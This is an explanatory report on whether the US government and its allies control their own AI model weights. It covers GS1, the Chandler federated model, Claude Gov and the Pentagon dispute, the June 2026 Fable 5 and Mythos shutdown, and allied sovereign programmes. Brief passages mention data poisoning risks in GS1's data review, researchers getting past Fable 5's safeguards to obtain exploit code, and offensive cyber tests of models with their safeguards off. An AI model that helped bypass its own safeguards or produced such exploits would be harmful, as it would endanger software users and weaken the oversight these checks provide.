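The first deadline was originally 6 August, but it had been postponed to 14 August by the time the Department of Energy (2026) published its own announcement of the open-model initiative on 7 August. The department expects to open new windows about every three months. Arcee promised to release GS1 before the end of 2026, so material from the later windows will probably go into GS1's successors.

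There is no public sign yet that Arcee has released the model. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's main web page, listed no release in its latest news in mid-September 2026. The timetable is tight. Arcee says it took a series of training runs over six months to work up to Trinity Large, and the first outside data for GS1 was not due until the end of August.

GS1's open weights will give the government no protection from theft, because anyone will be able to download them, along with a technical report on the model. If a laboratory then trained GS1 further on secret data, the adapted copy would still be based on a public model.

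The department and Arcee do not claim otherwise. They want open weights so that a laboratory can keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it without depending on a company's servers. These are good reasons, and open weights also address the fear that a vendor might withdraw its model. Arcee also wants American institutions to have an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, which would help with the conflict between control and trust in Grogan's proposal.

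GS1 will not be trained on the secret material that would make a government model most distinctive. The department checks that everything its laboratories contribute is fit for release, which should rule out classified data. It is also unclear how well the project will guard against data poisoning. Outside contributions must pass five stages of review: scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. None of these is specifically a search for planted examples, although reviewers could include one in their technical checks.

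### The weapons laboratories' prototype

Chandler is the closest thing to a government-exclusive model that the department has disclosed. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built it jointly with NNSA funding, and Sandia announced it in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*. The team named it after a city in Arizona, chosen as a symbolic midpoint between the three laboratories.

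Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share, even with the other two. Normally a developer would gather all the data in one place before training. The laboratories used federated training instead, which produces one model from several sites that exchange weights but not data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes the process, which goes like this:

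1. Every laboratory starts with the same model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own data and its own computers. The three copies now differ slightly, because they have learned from different documents.
3. The laboratories exchange their updated weights, and the software averages them one by one. If a particular weight is now 0.53 at Sandia, 0.49 at Los Alamos and 0.54 at Livermore, it becomes 0.52 in the shared model.
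4. Each laboratory takes the averaged model and begins the next round.

NVFlare, a free program from the chipmaker Nvidia, managed the exchange. Each site did its own training with Torchtitan, a software library from Meta. The laboratories have different machines, so researchers at Sandia and Livermore checked that Torchtitan ran well on chips from both Nvidia and AMD. Their tests included runs on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer. The laboratories also had to sign an agreement before they could share weights.

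Averaging works as long as the copies stay fairly similar. If the laboratories trained for too long between exchanges, or if their data had very little in common, the average could be worse than any of the three copies. More frequent exchanges help, but each one requires sending all the weights between sites. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, each laboratory would send 140 gigabytes in every round.

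Federated training protects each laboratory's data from the others, but it does not protect the finished model from theft. It may even make theft easier, because three sites hold the weights and a thief needs to break into only one. The weights could also reveal some of the data, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text. Sandia says that researchers are still working on ways to stop this model from repeating what it learned.

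The laboratories built Chandler to fill gaps in what commercial models know, not because they feared that someone would steal a commercial model. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said that commercial language models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission. The companies that make them have never had access to the nuclear weapons documents that would answer many of those questions. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the NNSA programme that paid for the work, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data.

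This is a good argument for training on secret data, but not necessarily for a separate base model. NNSA could train a commercial model further on the same documents, or let it look them up on a closed network like the one at Los Alamos that already runs OpenAI's models. The laboratories have published no scores for Chandler, so outsiders can't tell whether it answers weapons questions better than a commercial model with access to the same files.

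They have also not published its size or said which model, if any, they started from. It is unclear whether the pilot used classified data, because Hammond was talking about what NNSA will need, and Sandia describes the data only as sensitive and specialised.

The most important missing detail is whether the laboratories trained Chandler from scratch, which would make it a government-trained model, or adapted an open-weight model. Their use of Torchtitan does not settle this, because developers can use the software for either purpose.

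The laboratories seem more likely to have adapted a copy of an existing model. Training a capable language model from scratch usually takes trillions of tokens of general text, most of it public, and the laboratories would have had no reason to keep public text in three separate places. They may also have a good reason not to name the original model, because if they did, an adversary would know which one to study.

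## What do US defense and intelligence agencies keep for themselves?

US defense and intelligence agencies keep their data, and often the computers that process it, to themselves. They do not seem to have sole possession of any frontier model. Every one they have acknowledged using came from a company that still has the weights.

Product names such as "ChatGPT Mil", "Claude Gov" and "Grok for Government" can wrongly suggest that the models belong to the state. Such a name may refer to a separate set of weights or to the usual weights hosted in a more secure facility.

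| System | Where it runs | Who else has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | A government supercomputer on a classified network | OpenAI |
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, through a contractor | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Mil | A government environment for unclassified work | OpenAI |
| Military versions trained on classified data (proposed) | Accredited data centres | Not public |

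### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

The Venado supercomputer is the best-documented case. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on the machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* added that the company would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model". By August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Venado was running o3, which paying customers had been able to use since its public release in April.

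The announcements describe an installation and don't mention further training for the laboratories. The laboratories gained the freedom to ask classified questions. NNSA says the subjects include protection against biological threats as well as the weapons work.

The weights must be on Venado in some form, because a computer cannot run a model without loading them. But the laboratory may not own them, and its staff may not even be able to copy them. A vendor can deliver encrypted weights and control the key, and a licence can require the customer to delete everything when the contract ends. The terms of this deal are not public.

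Venado would also be poorly suited to training a rival to o3. According to NNSA, it has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which pairs an ordinary processor with an AI chip. That may be plenty for answering questions from three laboratories, but frontier developers train their models on many times more chips.

### Claude Gov

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, a defense software contractor, hosted Anthropic's model, Claude. Until early 2026, no other large language model was publicly known to work on those networks.

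Staff used Claude through tools such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's product for national security customers, mainly to turn large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot than an agent and had no connection to weapons.

How much Claude Gov's weights differ from the ordinary Claude's is not public. Claude Gov is an adapted copy if Anthropic trained the weights further for government work, and a hosted copy if the company changed only the system prompt and the filters around the model. Someone who stole the ordinary Claude's weights would learn more about Claude Gov if it is a hosted copy. Either way, the government is not the only holder of Claude Gov's weights, because Anthropic made them and has its own copy.

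The government may never have held a copy of Claude. *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a February 2026 Reuters report carried by iTnews, describes Claude as available in classified settings only through third parties. Anthropic had earlier told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Apparently, a contractor ran the model for the Defense Department, and officials could use it without possessing it. They also had to follow Anthropic's usage policies, which became the subject of a long fight.

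### The dispute with Anthropic

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives Anthropic's account of how the dispute began. The Defense Department started using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. In September 2025 it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the department rejected these terms too because it wanted no constraints on lawful use.

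In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth sent two formal notices in early March, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

Courts reached different decisions on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and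 its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the government had urged the full court to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

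The September ruling also bears on whether to use a hosted model or a separate one. The majority noted that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would manipulate the model's design to block work the department considered necessary and within the contract.

Moving the model to a government machine removes only part of that risk. Developers train many refusals into the weights, so a copy on a classified network will refuse much of what the original refuses. A copy that stays the same would give the government time to find those refusals, though the vendor could change the next version.

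Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think that the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her distinction matters in practice because a customer can plan around a restriction that the vendor has announced.

A government that trained its own model could avoid the problem, because the model would contain only restrictions that officials had chosen or accepted. It could also commission a reserved model and settle the terms before training began. The Pentagon instead turned to other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American, it then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. The Pentagon therefore still had to deal with one of the limits it had objected to.

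### Is the Pentagon building its own models?

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was "working to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) and of efforts to install a different one, so he was describing the department hosting models that had already been trained rather than building its own.

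The department's later deals fit that reading. Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon announces AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia* lists seven companies that agreed to deploy models on classified networks, the five in its title plus SpaceX and Reflection. Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* puts the number of developers at eight. Nvidia publishes the weights of some of its models, so anyone, including the government, could keep a copy of those permanently.

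Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), had already committed to buying from companies. When it awarded contracts to leading AI developers, it described its policy as a "commercial-first approach".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks the department's mistake was to rely on one model, whoever made it. At a press roundtable reported by Vincent, he asked what would have happened if the department had picked a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier." He wants several models because the leader changes every month or even every week. This is a good argument for having many suppliers and against depending on a single government-trained model, since the department would again be relying on one supplier, and one with much less experience of staying at the frontier. A government model might still be worth having as a fallback in case every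 vendor withdrew.

Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's government cloud business, told Nextgov/FCW in remarks carried by Defense One that the Pentagon wants "to replace Anthropic with four model providers". He expects it to use different models for writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and choosing targets, each more finely tuned to its purpose. That would mean more adapted copies of the providers' models, but the government wouldn't have to train any base models itself.

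Replacing hosted models takes longer than the technology requires. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple. But a new model must first pass security reviews, and Kahn calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating". Staff also have to learn the new model's faults. Kahn worries that for a while they will check for Claude's mistakes and miss those of its replacement. By 10 September, six months after the formal notices, about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to Michael, who expected to finish that month.

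A government-controlled model could stay in service until staff were ready to switch. A fixed hosted copy could too if the contract allowed it, although its users would fall further behind the newest models the longer they waited.

Most Pentagon employees use commercial models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that has had more than 1.7 million users. The department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026, alongside Google's Gemini, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT Mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI says that data on the platform stays in the government's environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. These protections apply to the data and do not settle who controls the model weights.

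Vincent calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", but the details of the tuning are not public. The companies may have trained the models further, or they may have done little more than relax their rules, since OpenAI agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions for the platform, according to the Reuters report in iTnews. The first features of ChatGPT Mil were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which the public ChatGPT also has.

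One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home can produce as much work as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil does not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's estimate, and the complaint is about the software around the models, which separate model weights would not improve. The department, however, told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

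Stanley told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that the department was considering moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels (ExecutiveGov, 2026). This would again change where the models run, letting staff use them on more highly classified material.

On 18 November 2026 the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, and he spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence", according to Soldier Systems (2026). Sovereign AI usually means AI that a state can run, and in the strong sense also train, without another state's permission. For the United States, a model from an American company can meet that standard. Stanley's phrase is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon plans to train a model itself, since it is also compatible with buying everything from vendors.

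### Training on classified data

The Pentagon may go further than hosting. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the department was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a summary of that report, names OpenAI and xAI as examples of companies that might take part.

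Models on classified networks can currently read secret documents but cannot learn from them. A model trained on such documents could draw on thousands of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments without a user having to find the relevant ones. However, anyone who stole the model's weights might be able to extract some of those secrets.

The department would bring together a copy of a company's model and the classified data in data centres that the government has accredited for secret projects. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with security clearance. Before using any classified data, the department planned to test how well the models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

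The department would keep ownership of the data, according to The Decoder. The ownership terms for the new weights are not public, and they will determine how much independence the government gains. If the weights contained secrets, the government would presumably classify them, so the company could not sell them to the public or take them back to its own offices. The government could therefore have exclusive use of the weights even if the company owned them. But as the owner, the company could still refuse to update the model or object to how the military used it, much as Anthropic did.

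The two sides could also divide the weights between them. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, a developer leaves an existing grid of weights, *W*, unchanged and trains two much smaller grids, *B* and *A*. The adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two small grids together contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many.

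Under such a deal, the government could own *B* and *A*, which would hold whatever the model had learned from the secret data, and the company could keep *W*. *B* and *A* would be useless without *W*, so the government would still need a licence to run its own military model. It is unknown whether the Pentagon would use this method.

Even if an agency fully owned the resulting model, it would still be an adapted copy of the company's commercial model, so anyone who stole the commercial model would have what the agency's model was built from.

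There is no public sign that training on classified data has begun. The "military-tuned" models that DefenseScoop described in September 2026 were those on GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work.

### Models that companies hold back

A model can be restricted without being exclusive to a government. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, an early model in its Mythos line, to selected organisations because the model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Defense One reported that US officials had drafted policies to let agencies use Mythos while the government was still fighting Anthropic in court. Michael treated Mythos as a turning point for cyber operations and asked how the government was "going to deal with cyber".

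Restricted release gives a government one of the benefits of an exclusive model, because an adversary cannot buy a subscription and probe the model for weaknesses. But the agencies share the model with private organisations, and Anthropic can admit more customers at any time. The US government can also cut customers off, as it did to allied governments in June 2026. Anthropic keeps the weights, so anyone who stole them from the company would have the same model that the agencies use. The restriction may increase the risk of theft, since an adversary that cannot rent a model has more reason to steal it.

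The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure government systems, seems more interested in access to many models than in having exclusive ones. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency has a leading role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models, though the deputy director did not say which companies had joined. A former defence official told Defense One that the agency also takes part in security testing of models before they go onto GenAI.mil.

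Access for testing can range from sending a model questions to examining its weights, but the developer always keeps the model. This may suit the NSA well, because an agency that studies everyone's models can learn how adversaries might use them and warn other agencies about faults in the models they have bought. It would learn much less about other developers' models by studying only a private model of its own.

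### Does the government have a frontier model to itself?

No publicly known American frontier model has weights that only the government holds. Chandler, the weapons laboratories' prototype, may have exclusive weights, but there is no evidence that it is a frontier model. The commercial models on classified networks are much more capable than anything the government is known to have trained, but their makers also hold the weights. The classified-training plan could produce the first model that is both exclusive and close to the frontier, if the company keeps no copy of the new weights.

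A secret model is possible, and the agencies would have good reason not to announce it. An adapted copy would be fairly easy to hide, because further training needs far less computing than base training and could run in an existing classified data centre. Secret base training at the frontier is less plausible, because it would take tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, and researchers whose absence the AI companies would probably notice.

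The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 also suggests that it had no secret frontier model. Michael said that when the dispute with Anthropic began, he could not just "turn on a few other models that easily", and the department then spent months moving its classified work to other companies' products. It would have had much less reason to do so if it had a comparable model of its own.

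## What have US allies built for themselves?

US allies have trained or paid for several models of their own, mostly because they fear losing access to American ones. Their leaders say much less about the risk that an adversary could steal a model that governments share with the public. Most allied programmes publish their models' weights, so no foreign government can take the models away, but any adversary can download and study them.

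### How allies lost access in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity, through its Project Glasswing programme. About 150 organisations had access, in more than fifteen countries including France, Germany, Japan, Australia and South Korea, according to Clubic's French report *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They worked in fields such as energy, water, health and telecommunications.

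Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any foreign person, "wherever located". Bloomberg saw the letter, and The Straits Times carries its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. US export law also treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

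The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and contained no details of the security concern.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it gave the same tasks to weaker models and that many of them found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Although this is Anthropic's account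 of its own product, it is specific.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could end up using the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tech Policy Press relays a single-source account that officials thought a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer or distil it. If that account is right, the allies lost access because US officials feared the model would be copied.

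Export lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the authority. Anthropic's weights never left the United States, and foreign customers only queried them over the internet, which the export rules had not generally treated as an export. Mondaq's legal note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. These doubts offer allies little comfort, because Anthropic complied within hours, before any court could rule.

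On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence but changed nothing for Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter and notes that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A water company in France therefore still could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer at one of the approved organisations could use it again.

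The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding work more often. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for the approved American organisations and was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

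Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government research. It made no similar promise to allied governments in that announcement.

Hosting its own copy of the models would have best protected an ally against a cut-off and spared it the shutdown, but allies could not buy one. Anthropic had told reporters the year before that it doesn't share its weights, and under the June letter it would have needed a licence to send a copy abroad.

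### What allied leaders asked for

Two days after the shutdown, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He blamed nobody, but in his view the mistake would be to accept the dependence and not build alternatives.

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, the following week. French President Emmanuel Macron was glad that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He pleaded for access and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, wanted democracies to have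 unrestricted access so they could protect their infrastructure.

Several delegations talked to Lutnick about a "trusted partner" status that could cover both countries and private companies, but the summit ended without an agreement on it. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). That proposal also produced nothing binding, and common rules would not have given allies a copy of any model.

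Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wanted democracies to build both the most capable AI and "the second most capable AI", so that China would not hold second place. He has an obvious commercial interest in the idea, as does Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who told the summit that the main issue for other countries was control over their AI supply. The shutdown united European leaders in calling for the continent's own frontier models, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*.

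These reported remarks are all about access. Nobody at Evian seems to have argued that a spy could steal Claude and use the copy to find weaknesses in an allied ministry's tools. A programme designed around these complaints would aim for models that nobody can switch off, but it might not keep the weights secret.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea has the strongest allied programme by test scores. Companies train the models and compete for chips that the Ministry of Science and ICT pays for, and the ministry drops the lowest scorers after each round. The contest began with five teams. On 18 August 2026 the ministry cut the field from four teams to three, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It will choose two finalists early in 2027, according to *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

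Each team is due to have about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 AI chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first. The ministry estimates that renting this many for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (between $80 million and $90 million) for all three. This excludes whatever the companies spend themselves.

The best Korean model has gained on the best in the world. Lee reports the scores below in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. They come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests.

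| Date | Best Korean score | Best score overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 32 | 51 (GPT-5.2) | 19 |
| August 2026 | 47 (Motif 3) | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 16 |

Motif 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models and first among all models from outside the United States and China. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) call it the best open model not made in China in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Yet its maker, Motif Technologies, was the team the ministry eliminated in August.

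The scoring explains this odd result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten experts for 35 and users for 25. According to *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han, 2026), Motif's 47 on the index was worth only 11.75 points. Motif got 24.6 points for benchmarks overall, above the four-team average of 22.5, but only 14.1 from users, below the average of 17.6. The ministry was rewarding companies that would put a model to use in Korea, and a government that wanted the most capable model possible would have weighted the contest differently.

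The other models are large too. Ahn and Seo (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor. The model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. SK Telecom has also tested it in defence, manufacturing, legal and tax work, and the expert panel gave the company good marks for these trials.

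Ryu Je-myeong, the vice-minister in charge, linked the programme directly to national security. He cited Mythos 5 and China's Kimi K3 as signs of how fast the race was moving, and said countries were now using export controls to put themselves first, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

But the Korean programme also releases its models openly. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, praised it as a good example of government-led open-source policy. Open release makes the models very hard to withdraw, and a North Korean intelligence officer can download the same weights as a ministry in Seoul.

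### Open weights and national companies

The other programmes are smaller or younger. Nearly all of them either publish their models' weights or have the government buy from a company in its own country.

| Programme | Who trains the model | Public support | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's competition | Companies and their partners | About 120 billion won of chip rental for six months | Yes |
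| Apertus (Switzerland) | Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre | Public research budgets and a public supercomputer | Yes |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Universities, companies and computing centres | A budget of €37.4 million, more than half of it from the EU | Yes |
| UK national model | A consortium of British firms | Use of the Isambard-AI supercomputer | Planned |
| French defence agreement | Mistral, a company | A contract with the armed forces ministry | For some Mistral models |

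Apertus is the clearest foreign example of public bodies training a base model. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger version is about a tenth the size of SK Telecom's model. Switzerland is neutral, so it is a US partner rather than an ally. The developers released the weights and training code and described their data in detail, which would satisfy much of Khlaaf's demand for traceability and leaves nothing to steal.

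OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, has a similar purpose for European languages. Its whole budget is about half of what South Korea's ministry plans to spend on chips in six months. All four Korean models scored 31 or more on the August index, ahead of the main European and Canadian models, so the main European models scored at most about half as high as Claude Opus 5.

Britain is putting money into both computers and companies. Woodward and Rogoyski list £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, a £750 million national supercomputer planned for that year, and a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million to invest in domestic firms. A consortium is building the national model, due in late 2026, on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts of power. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials don't claim to be trying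 to match the leaders.

The French arrangement is the most clearly military of the five. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This addresses the fear of an American cut-off, because a French company answers to French law. But it does little to prevent theft of the model weights if the army runs the same ones that Mistral sells to banks.

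Changing suppliers also changes which company a spy has to break into, and a smaller national company may have less money to spend on security than the leading American ones. A French agency that moved from Claude to a Mistral model would rely less on an American supplier but would quite possibly face a greater risk of espionage.

India has kept its ambitions modest. It supports companies such as Sarvam, which trains models on Indian languages for use in health and education. Japan pays for a limited set of domestic models and computers as a fallback, and otherwise keeps buying from abroad.

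The United Arab Emirates, a close American partner, has spent the most. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it developed the open-weight Falcon models. It still depends on the United States, having accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a five-gigawatt computing campus. About 70 per cent of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four out of five of those partners are American.

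### Running a model versus training one

Woodward and Rogoyski argue in an August 2026 paper that most of these governments should stop short of training frontier models because of the cost. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they call the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A country with little AI industry would also have to find researchers.

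Running models is much cheaper. The paper roughly estimates that national computers able to serve open-weight or licensed models to government offices and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and staff to test and operate the models cost tens of millions a year.

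The two authors combine these into a layered strategy. A government would buy from at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and store the weights of an open model on its own machines. It would regularly practise switching sensitive work to the open model, so that another shutdown would leave it with a weaker system instead of none. Its diplomats would ask for the assurances missing in June, such as published criteria for restrictions, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. The rest of the money would go on training people and on basic cybersecurity, which they think almost certainly buys more protection per pound than training a model.

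Similarly, in a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told US national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

The phrase "different producer countries" is the weak point, because by producer states Woodward and Rogoyski mean, in practice, the United States and China. A bank in Lisbon can perhaps buy from both, but the Portuguese army will not send its plans to a Chinese service. For defence work, the second supplier has to come from another country, which is a decent argument for the models that South Korea and France are paying for, even if they are less capable than the leading ones.

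The open-weight fallback has problems too. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that customers like open models because no country can suddenly ban their use. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about American cut-offs may turn to Chinese models. But in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restricting those models as well. A government that has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, but one that runs them through an American cloud company could lose access just as it lost Fable 5. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski want the files stored at home.

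Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, is a strong test case for how good the fallback is. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models on cyber tasks. On a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser component, the best closed models gained full control of the program about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times out of ten.

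The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite that performance. An ally that lost access to Mythos 5 and fell back on Kimi K3 would still notice the difference in the work Project Glasswing was for, but might hardly notice it when summarising documents or sorting security alerts.

### Satellites as a precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski expect allies to keep building alternatives anyway, because they did so with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. It never had to use that power against Europe, but the possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo. Russia revived its own system and China built another, bringing the combined cost of the three to tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski mean this mainly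 as a warning to Washington that allies won't fully trust promises of access.

The Galileo precedent is good evidence about motives, but weaker evidence about whether the effort would succeed with AI. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, and a position accurate to a metre stays just as useful throughout. An AI model falls behind its rivals within months, so Europe would have to build something like Galileo repeatedly.

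Galileo has a signal that anyone can use and an encrypted service that only authorised government users can receive. The closest equivalent in AI would be a programme that offers both a public European model and a separate government-exclusive one. None of the five programmes in the table does this.

### Does South Korea prove them wrong?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They rely on an April 2026 count in which all fifty top-ranked models were American or Chinese. The best counterexample is South Korea, whose programme isn't among the six they compare. By August, the South Korean company Motif was among the top ten companies worldwide when each was ranked by its best model.

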